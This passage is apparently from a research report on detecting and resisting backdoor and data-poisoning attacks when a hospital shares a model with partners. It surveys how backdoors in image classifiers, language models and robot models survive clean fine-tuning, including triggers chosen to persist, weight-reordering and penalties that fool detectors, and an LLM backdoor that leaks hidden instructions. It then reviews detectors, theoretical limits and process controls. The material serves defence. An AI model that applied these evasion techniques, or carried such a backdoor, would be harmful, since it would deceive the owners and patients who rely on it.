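Wei and colleagues explain the failures by looking at two losses. Clean fine-tuning lowers the loss on clean images and takes no account of the loss on triggered images with the target label, which is also low at the start. Write L_b for this second loss, θ_0 for the poisoned weights and δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If the attacker's training reached a minimum of L_b, its gradient there is zero, and a small change raises the loss by approximately:

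L_b(θ_0 + δ) − L_b(θ_0) ≈ ½ δᵀ H δ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around θ_0. The increase in loss grows with the square of the distance from θ_0, so moving half as far does a quarter of the damage to the trigger. Fine-tuning that starts from a good model usually moves only a short way. Moving further in the same direction after fine-tuning had stopped sharply reduced the trigger's success rate and hardly changed the loss on clean images.

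The formula assumes that L_b is exactly at a minimum, which training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images does not guarantee. Clean images from a subpopulation whose labels were flipped can also weaken the bias, because their gradient directly opposes the false label.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, describes similar findings. In one study, fine-tuning the feature layers, the final classifier or both was largely ineffective. In another, fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights. One proposed remedy is to give the final classifier new random weights before fine-tuning the whole network.

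Results differ on whether fine-tuning works mostly because the weights move further in some experiments than in others. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned networks at several learning rates. At 0.0001, the trigger still worked after 100 passes through the data. At 0.001 it faded gradually, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one pass, but accuracy fell. They therefore designed a schedule that repeatedly raises the rate to 0.1 and lowers it again. This cut the success rate of the faint pattern from 99.8% to 8.1%, about chance level for ten classes, and kept accuracy at roughly 94%.

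An honest partner normally fine-tunes at a low learning rate so that the owner's model forgets less of what it has learned. The low rate therefore also preserves any bias that a dishonest partner planted earlier.

The aggressive schedule also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, the faint pattern still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 disabled almost all the triggers, but lowered the accuracy of the network with the faint pattern from 91.9% to 88.1%. The first hospital might have enough data with its 20,000 mammograms, but a partner with 1,500 probably would not.

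Wei and colleagues instead move the last layer as far from its starting weights as they can while keeping the clean loss within a limit. With the same 2,500 pictures, the faint pattern's success rate fell to 0.2% and accuracy dropped by 1.2 points. The method is promising for an owner who suspects a trigger, but its effect on what an honest partner has taught the model is unknown.

An attacker who expects the model to be cleaned can prepare by looking for weights around which L_b stays low in every direction, so that H is small. When Wei and colleagues tested this, the patch trigger still succeeded 71.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.5% in the main experiment. Their own method still reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

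How the attacker plants the trigger also matters when the shared part of the model is an encoder, a network that turns images into features. Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole poisoned encoder for one pass cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024), a different attack on encoders still succeeded 83.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 after 30 passes of clean fine-tuning, and 24.6% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet after 15 passes. On streams of new tasks, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports average losses of under 2% per task.

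### Copying the model into a fresh network

The owner can also discard the returned weights after using distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the existing one's outputs on a set of images. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), several artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the original image classifiers but almost never in copies distilled on clean images. Those images never brought out the triggered behaviour, so the copies had no examples of it to imitate.

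The same paper presents an attack that survives copying by tying the target label to a property that already occurs in ordinary images. The bias passes to the copy only to the extent that the images used for copying contain that property.

This suggests a trade-off that nobody seems to have tested on a flipped subpopulation. If the first hospital distilled the returned classifier on its own mammograms, the copy would probably stop responding to an artificial mark but learn to call smooth-edged cancers benign, since the original does so on those images. Fine-tuning on the radiologists' labels would be better at correcting the errors on smooth-edged cancers but worse at removing the response to the mark. An owner with its own labelled images could combine the two methods, using the returned model's outputs only where they do not contradict a confirmed diagnosis.

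### Triggers designed to survive

In recent work on language and robot models, the attacker poisons a model before releasing it and has no control over what users do next. A dishonest partner is in much the same position once the owner has adopted its version and an honest party takes over training. However, these results concern triggers, and none involves an image classifier.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a backdoor in three small language models that made them refuse to answer when a sentence they had to judge as positive or negative contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data in two rounds, first on sentences from the same task, then on programming and mathematics problems with some of those sentences mixed in as rehearsal. The table shows the attack's success rates for the one-billion-weight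 Llama 3.2 model.

| How the attacker planted the behaviour | Before clean training | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen to make the attack easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger chosen to agree with clean training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last method chooses the trigger by gradient matching, so that training on clean sentences also tends to maintain the planted behaviour. On a smaller model, the cosine similarity between the gradients for clean training and for the planted behaviour (1 when they point the same way) was 0.20 with a fixed trigger and 0.60 with the chosen one. After clean training, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with the fixed trigger and 100% with the chosen one.

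Rehearsing the original task can also preserve the attack, which is a serious problem for an owner who relies on rehearsal. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a second round with no sentences from the original task cut the attack's success rate to 67%, but accuracy on that task fell to 80.8%. With clean rehearsal, accuracy was 87.8% and the success rate was back at 100%, because the planted behaviour depended on the same ability that rehearsal preserved. For a flipped subpopulation, rehearsal should help the owner, provided the old examples include the target group.

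As a side effect of the attack, the poisoned 1.5-billion-weight model solved 41% of the mathematics problems after both rounds, while a model that was never poisoned solved 58.9%. A user with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the difference. The two smaller models showed no such loss. The clean training data also came from the task the attackers had chosen the trigger for, although a variant that targeted mathematics problems survived equally well.

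Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, obtained a much weaker result. Their trigger is the length of the input, and it makes the model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. They planted this backdoor using programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, close to the 91.68% of a model with no backdoor.

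Some ordinary inputs are long, so a length trigger occurs naturally and clean training data can contradict it. Another of their experiments included such contradictory examples, though in the poisoned training data rather than in a later round. With 100 clean examples that met the length condition and had correct labels, the success rate was 78.1% for a trigger that required one exact length and 94.9% for one that accepted any length above a threshold. This agrees with the prediction that natural triggers fade, but not with the idea that they fade quickly.

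### Robots and the layers that hardly move

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a model more than others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured this in models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the movements. The researchers planted a backdoor only in the stable parts, using an object such as a blue mug as the trigger, and then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations of other tasks.

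On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, the attack's average success rate after clean fine-tuning was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method, BadVLA. Planting the backdoor in all the weights lowered the rate to 42.2%, and planting it in the parts that change most lowered it to 10.8%. This is good evidence that location matters, because the three versions of the attack differed only in where the attackers planted the backdoor. The comparison with BadVLA is less fair, because BadVLA was designed for an attacker who can influence the later fine-tuning.

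"Success" here means that the robot fails at its task when the trigger is in view, relative to how often it normally succeeds. On a real robot arm, attack success was 79.8% for the new method and 36.6% for BadVLA. But even the unpoisoned robot completed only 29.3% of its tasks. The poisoned robot completed 28.3% without the trigger mug and about 5% with it, so the 79.8% is a drop from an already low completion rate.

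*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested an attack that makes a robot follow a different path when it sees the trigger. The attack succeeded 86.4% of the time before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. The paper attributes part of this decline to the robot becoming somewhat worse at its ordinary tasks, rather than to removal of the backdoor.

If image classifiers behave similarly, a third hospital that retrains only the last layers would leave a bias in the earlier layers unchanged. Training every layer is better for the owner, but the early layers may still change very little at a low learning rate.

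### When the dishonest partner returns

Some planted behaviour appears only after someone adapts the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes this effect, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a laboratory demonstration of it, with no recorded case in deployed systems.

A partner in the share-and-return loop may not need its bias to last, because it can plant the bias again in a later round. Sha and colleagues cleaned a CIFAR-10 network until its patch trigger worked only 7.3% of the time, then let the attacker fine-tune it once more with 10% poisoned data. The trigger's success rate returned to 93.5% within two passes, while a network that had never contained the trigger needed seven passes to reach a similar level. The cleaning had evidently not removed the trigger completely, and the same happened with every other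 defence they tried. An owner who cleans the classifier after the second hospital's round would have to clean it again each time that hospital takes part.

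## Can the owner tell a poisoned model from an honestly fine-tuned one?

The returned model differs from the one the owner sent out even if the partner was honest, so the owner has to decide whether honest training on data the owner has never seen could have produced the change.

The owner has three advantages. It still has the model it shared, it has labelled test images that the partner has never seen, and it can refuse a model without proving that anyone cheated.

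### An auto-encoder trained on normal activations

El Moadine and colleagues designed their detector for this decision. It uses the activation maps of the second-to-last layer, which are the values that the final layer turns into class scores. The owner runs images through the model it wants to protect, records these values and trains an auto-encoder on them. An encoder compresses the list of activations a into a shorter list, and a decoder rebuilds a list â from the compressed one. Training lowers the reconstruction error:

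‖a − â‖²

The auto-encoder's compressed list is too short to store every detail, so the auto-encoder has to rely on regularities in the activations it trains on. It rebuilds activations with the same regularities accurately and others poorly. When the partner returns its model, the owner runs chosen images through it, passes their activations to the auto-encoder and checks the reconstruction errors. Errors well above the usual level suggest poisoning.

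Suppose the layer has only two values, and in the shared model the second is always twice the first. Benign masses give values near (1, 2) and malignant ones near (3, 6). An auto-encoder that compresses the pair to one number learns the line these pairs lie on and moves every pair to the nearest point on it. The table shows this for one smooth-edged malignant mass.

| Version of the model | Activations | Rebuilt activations | Error |
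|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | 0 |
| Honestly fine-tuned | (3.1, 6) | (3.02, 6.04) | 0.008 |
| Poisoned, with unusual activations | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Poisoned, with the activations of a benign mass | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 |

The reconstruction error reveals the poisoned model in the third row but not the one in the last row, which produces the activations of an ordinary benign mass when shown the cancer. A plain auto-encoder can't catch this because it has no information about what the image shows. Razmi and Xiong (2021) address a similar problem in detecting poisoned training examples by combining reconstruction error with classification error. Their detector needs the training data, so it would help an honest partner check images from outsiders more than it would help the owner.

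El Moadine and colleagues report that reconstruction errors distinguish poisoning from honest fine-tuning on several network architectures, including a model that detects breast masses in mammograms. How well this would work for the first hospital depends on which images it chooses. If none of them are in the target set, the errors can reflect only the attack's side effects on other images. The method also cannot detect an attack that changes only the final layer, because the activations before that layer stay the same.

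The owner also needs to know how large an honest model's errors can be. It could fine-tune copies of the shared model on public mammograms from other scanners and measure the errors of each. But an honest model could still exceed the limit if the second hospital's scanner is more unusual than any of these.

### FedCAM

In federated learning the server can compare many models in the same round. Bellafqira and colleagues use this in FedCAM, which also examines the second-to-last layer. The server keeps 100 labelled probe images secret from the clients. (The paper calls them a "trigger set", but they have nothing to do with the trigger of a backdoor.)

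Before federated training starts, the server trains a separate model of the same architecture on the probe images and saves a copy after each pass through them. It records the activations of every copy and trains a conditional variational auto-encoder on them. The auto-encoder is variational because its encoder produces a probability distribution instead of a single compressed list, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from a sample of that distribution. It is conditional because both parts also receive the image's label. The label could help with the last row of the table above, since a benign mass produces unusual activations for an image labelled "malignant".

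In each round, the server runs the probe images through the model of every client u and collects the activations F_u. It subtracts their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' activations:

F̂_u = F_u − GeoMed(F_1, …, F_U)

Y stands for the labels of the probe images and U for the number of clients in the round. The server then computes each client's mean squared reconstruction error, and the average of these errors over the round:

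ε_u = MSE(CVAE(F̂_u, Y), F̂_u)

α = (ε_1 + … + ε_U) / U

It rejects every model with ε_u > α and averages the rest.

The FedCAM experiment used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and 1,000 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. In separate tests, 10% and 30% of the clients were malicious. In the backdoor attack, they added a white square of 10 × 10 pixels to pictures of an 8 and labelled them 3. The square covers about an eighth of each picture, so it was not a subtle trigger. With FedCAM, the merged model's accuracy stayed at about 90%, close to that of a model without an attack, and the backdoor failed from the start of training. FedCAM also withstood clients that sent random noise, identical values or reversed updates. An earlier method, FedCVAE, uses a condensed version of the weights where FedCAM uses activations, and it failed to stop the backdoor, especially when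 there were more attackers.

The threshold is a problem because it is the round's average error. Whenever the errors differ, at least one is above the average, so the server rejects at least one client even if all of them are honest. Suppose five honest clients have errors of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.18. The average is 0.13, and the server rejects two of them. Now add two attackers with errors of 5.0 and 0.5. The average rises to about 0.88, and the server rejects only the first attacker. An attacker who controls several clients could sacrifice one in this way to protect the others.

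In a serial hand-off, the owner has only one model to examine. The geometric median of one set of activations is that set, so F̂ is zero for every model, and ε always equals α. The rule in the paper's text then accepts every returned model, but the paper's pseudocode would reject every one because it keeps only models whose error is strictly below the average.

The owner could send the shared model to ten hospitals at once and compare the models they return, but one that stands out might come from a hospital with an unusual scanner rather than from an attacker. The clients in the experiment had random samples of the same digits, and Bellafqira and colleagues leave testing clients with different kinds of data to future work.

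### Judging a single model

Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, set the threshold before any client returns a model. The server trains a reference model on public data. For each input, it records the last hidden layer's activations, together with the input itself and the probability of the correct class. It then trains an auditor, a one-class classifier that learns what such records look like and marks any others as abnormal. When a client returns its weights, the server runs public test inputs through the client's model and counts the share of records that the auditor marks. It rejects the model if this share exceeds:

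P = h_test + |h_test − h_train|

h_train and h_test are the shares the auditor marks for the reference model on its training and test data. The threshold does not depend on other clients, so an owner with one returned model could use it.

The researchers tried this with classifiers of heartbeats and of human activities recorded by motion sensors, each with two honest clients and one malicious one. The table shows some of the results.

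| Test | Threshold | Honest clients | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, random false labels | 25% | 14.5% and 19.0% | 100% |
| Heartbeats, labels of two classes swapped | 25% | 12.1% and 21.3% | 47.7% |
| Activities, labels of ten classes swapped | 30% | 21.1% and 19.7% | 81.2% |
| Heartbeats, noise added to the weights | 25% | 9.9% and 9.7% | 96.1% |

The auditor separated every malicious client from the honest ones, but these attacks changed the model's behaviour on a large part of the data. An attack on a small group would barely change the share of abnormal results, just as it would barely change overall accuracy. If all 50 smooth-edged malignant masses among the first hospital's 5,000 test images became abnormal, the share would rise by only one percentage point. In the heartbeat tests, the threshold was ten points above the reference model's own rate. Raza and colleagues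 acknowledge that their method cannot detect small amounts of poisoning.

The threat model also gives the attacker full knowledge of the auditor, but the attacks used in the experiments did not take it into account. A dishonest partner could train a similar detector on its own images and add the detector's error to its training objective. This is harder if the owner keeps the probe images secret, because the partner can't check the errors on them.

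### Testing groups of images and looking for triggers

Testing each group separately can find an attack that doesn't show up in an overall score, but only if the test set contains the targeted group. If that group makes up a share p of all images, the chance that n random test images include none of it is (1 − p)^n. With 5,000 test images, the chance is about 0.7% for a tumour that appears in one image in a thousand, and about 61% for one in ten thousand.

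Other partners can supply some of the missing images. In Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, the server sends client updates to other clients, who test them on their private data. For each class, they report only whether the model still recognises it, because a malicious tester could otherwise report an enormous score for a poisoned model. The server never gives an update to the client that produced it, and it reduces the influence of updates that many testers mark as faulty. To save communication, it averages several updates before sending them out, which an owner with one returned model would not need to do.

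The first hospital could similarly ask the third to test what the second returned. This would also protect what the model learned from the third hospital's images, which the owner cannot test itself. But a single result for the whole "malignant" class might not reveal a loss of accuracy confined to smooth-edged masses, so the third hospital would have to report results for smaller groups within the class. The owner would also have to trust that the third hospital is not working with the second.

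Trigger inversion lets the owner search for a trigger without any image from the attacker. The owner takes ordinary images and looks for a small change that makes the model give them all the same label. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that such methods have to know the attacker's target label or try every possible one. The mammogram classifier has only two labels, so the owner can easily try both. The owner can also run this search on the shared model. A small pattern that makes the returned model, but not the shared one, classify malignant masses as benign would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

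The search for a trigger works much less well on language models because they have so many possible inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a competition in which the best gradient-based search recovered about 16% of the triggers in one language model, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did. The search also can't detect a model poisoned to misclassify a subpopulation, because that attack uses no trigger.

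An owner who has already adopted a model can instead check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, studies classifiers of network traffic and Android apps, which operators regularly retrain on new data. New data may look unusual because a new program has appeared or because an attacker has added a trigger, and only the first kind should be used for retraining. The paper's test repeatedly replaces some of an input's most important features with values from other examples and measures how much the model's average "malicious" score changes. The score should change sharply if the replacements damage a trigger.

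In one network-traffic test at a moderate noise level, scores changed by about 225% for inputs with a trigger, about 150% for Gmail traffic, which the model had never seen in training, and 25% to 75% for familiar kinds of traffic. A threshold of 140% to 160% worked best across the poisoned models. The Gmail average lies inside that range, so the filter would probably reject a good deal of honest new traffic. An earlier detector, which did not allow for new kinds of data, had an error rate of 32% on the network data and 72% when the Gmail traffic was added.

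The comparison is relevant to the two hospitals because images from a new scanner are also unusual without being malicious. But the method filters inputs and works only if noise can damage the trigger, so it would not protect a patient whose smooth-edged cancer is part of an ordinary mammogram.

### Comparing the returned weights with the ones sent out

The most direct way to compare the two models is to subtract the shared model's weights from the returned model's. In recent research on language models, studying such differences is called model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a certain topic into normal answers, and complying with harmful requests.

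Their weight-based method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer the most, then ranks the words that each direction makes the model more likely to produce. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Other methods translate the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on ordinary text into words, or list the words that the fine-tuned model is more likely to produce on that text.

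The best weight-based version ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The experimenters knew which words to look for, and they stress that this score is for comparing methods and is not a detector. An owner who didn't know the words would have to read the lists and guess.

An attacker could also evade each kind of comparison. When the experimenters penalised the backdoored model during training for behaving differently from the original on clean inputs, the comparisons of activations and outputs mostly failed, while the weight-based ones still worked. Honest partners may use the same kind of penalty to limit forgetting, so an owner can't treat it as evidence of poisoning. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer had the opposite effect. If every neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same outputs, but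 the differences between the two models' weights become meaningless. No method resisted both evasions. But honest fine-tuning at a low learning rate is very unlikely to reorder neurons, so an owner might reject a model for that alone.

Each backdoored model also had a control, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger at the top in many backdoored models, but it ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had found what the model learned to read, which need not be harmful. An owner should therefore test any method on honest fine-tunes before trusting its alarms. The statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs clean fine-tunes of the same original model, which an owner could produce, but no poisoned examples.

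An image classifier has no vocabulary, so its directions can't be translated into words. An older method, "Watch the Weights", is easier to adapt because it looks for inputs whose activations line up unusually well with the directions that changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that this method flagged 56% to 100% of prompts with a backdoor and at most 1% of others. In the toy classifier, the attack changes only the weight for smooth outlines, so the images that line up best with the change would be smooth-edged masses. A radiologist might recognise the pattern without anyone having to name the group in advance. But the method detects only behaviour that occurs in the inputs it examines, and in a real network a new scanner might cause a far larger change than the attack does.

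Some comparisons also require knowing the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same trigger-containing prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version to find the internal features that differ. This can help explain or remove a backdoor somebody has already found, but it does not find one for an owner who doesn't know the trigger.

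### Theoretical limits

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrusted firm to train a classifier. Its first construction relies on digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker with the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a chosen answer. Someone without the key who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered classifier and the original differ, so testing on images would not expose the attack.

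Another construction resists detection even by an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model that rely on random features, which are computed with weights drawn at random. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the replacements from truly random numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

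The share-and-return loop differs from both cases. The signature-based result covers an inspector who can only query the classifier, while the owner also has its weights and knows the original architecture. A network that verifies signatures would probably need extra parts or very unusual weights. The result for inspectors with the weights requires the trainer to choose the random starting values, whereas a partner starts from weights the owner has already trained. So neither proof directly shows that a partner can hide a backdoor from the owner. But the proofs do show that, if their assumptions hold, no detector can work for every kind of model, and nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning is safe from similar attacks.

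*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on the attacker instead. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a model that follows the rule must have learned it from those examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In tests on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

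This helps the owner less than it may seem to. The defender in the proof has examples of inputs with and without the trigger, while the first hospital has none with the trigger. The proof is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover a partner who edits the weights directly. Kaneko says the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids the limit because it plants the rule through the randomness of training.

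Neither result rules out detecting a flipped subpopulation, because the owner can measure that damage on ordinary images of the right kind.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if few partners cheat. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 returned model in 100 is poisoned, and that a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of honest ones. Of 1,000 returned models, 10 are poisoned and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990 honest models, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 or so flagged models are poisoned, which is about 15%. In general, if π is the poisoned share of all returned models, c the share of poisoned models that the detector flags and f the share of honest ones that it flags:

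poisoned share of flagged models = π·c / (π·c + (1 − π)·f)

| Poisoned share of returned models | Poisoned models flagged | Honest models flagged | Poisoned share of flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Reducing false alarms changes the result a lot, whereas catching nearly every poisoned model has little effect. The last row could describe a partner whom the owner already has reason to distrust. In the first row, an unflagged model has only about a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, so passing the test gives the owner some reassurance.

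A flag is better grounds for further tests than for an accusation. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the chance of poisoning would rise from 15% to about 77%. The mistakes are likely to be related, however, because both detectors may flag an honest model trained on data from an unusual scanner. The owner might still refuse every flagged model without further tests, since this would lose only about one in twenty honest improvements.

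Published experiments are usually too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. In the detailed results of Raza and colleagues, the auditor flagged none of the 32 updates from honest clients. Even if these were 32 independent tests, an auditor with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The tests were not independent, because the same two honest clients took part in every test of an application. The rate at which a detector catches poisoned models is just as uncertain if the experiment used only attacks that were not designed to evade it.

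### Controls on the process

The owner can also change the arrangement to give a partner or intruder less opportunity to poison the model. The table lists some ways to do this.

| Control | Attack it stops or limits | Attack that gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner trains on the partner's data itself | Any change to the training or weights by a partner or an intruder on its side | False labels and altered images | The partner has to disclose its data |
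| The owner freezes some layers | Changes to the frozen weights | Bias planted in the remaining layers | Less adaptation to the partner's images |
| The owner keeps every version | None, but it limits how long a known attack does harm | Any attack that nobody notices | Storage |
| The partner signs the file and a record of its origin | Someone who swaps the file on its way to the owner | A dishonest partner, or an intruder who acts before the signing | Managing the keys |
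| The partner proves that it ran the agreed training | Changes to the training or weights | False labels and altered images | Much more computing |

Even the label-flipping attack would be weaker if the owner did the training on the partner's data. Suppose 15 of the second hospital's 1,500 images (1%) show smooth-edged malignant masses, all labelled "benign". The first hospital could mix the 1,500 images with its own 20,000, which include about 200 such masses with correct labels. If all these masses had identical features, the model would predict cancer for them with a probability of about 93% (200/215). Mixing the data also prevents most forgetting. But hospitals share models largely because they can't or won't share images, so this control removes the main reason for sharing a model.

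The owner can easily enforce freezing by checking that the frozen weights came back unchanged. Freezing would stop backdoors like those that attackers hid in the stable layers of robot models. However, it can make other attacks easier. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, feature collision worked with a single image only when they trained the last layer alone, so an outsider who donates images might prefer a partner that trains only that layer. Freezing everything before the last layer also makes El Moadine and colleagues' detector useless, because the activations it reads cannot change.

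Keeping old versions takes little storage. A network with 25.6 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so the first hospital could store a hundred versions in about 10 gigabytes. If someone discovers a bias, the hospital can return to an earlier version. A signed record also identifies who trained each version. A signature doesn't prove that the training was honest, but having to sign the result may make a partner more reluctant to cheat.

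Goldwasser and colleagues discuss proofs of correct training, in which the trainer proves to the customer that it ran an agreed algorithm. The customer also has to supply the random numbers used in training or make sure that they are random, because the backdoors the paper describes can be hidden in them. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training. They consider the approach suitable for a firm that provides only computing power, and much harder to apply to one that also provides expertise. A partner in the share-and-return loop provides data, and a proof that it trained correctly on 1,500 images does not show that the labels are true. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input when the model is used, which can disable a trigger if the owner knows how large the attacker's changes can be. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the owner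 will add can prepare a trigger that survives it.

A more practical precaution is to run the shared model alongside the returned one and have a radiologist look at every case on which they disagree. In the running example, the two models disagree on 187 (3.7%) of the 5,000 test images. The returned model is newly right on 100 of these and newly wrong on 87, and the 187 include all 47 cancers that the attack hides. If future patients are similar, the radiologist would catch such cancers without anyone knowing which group the attacker chose or whether there was an attack. The check would also catch a triggered image that the shared model classifies correctly. The hospital has to run two models and pay for the extra readings, and the comparison model must predate the dishonest partner's first round.
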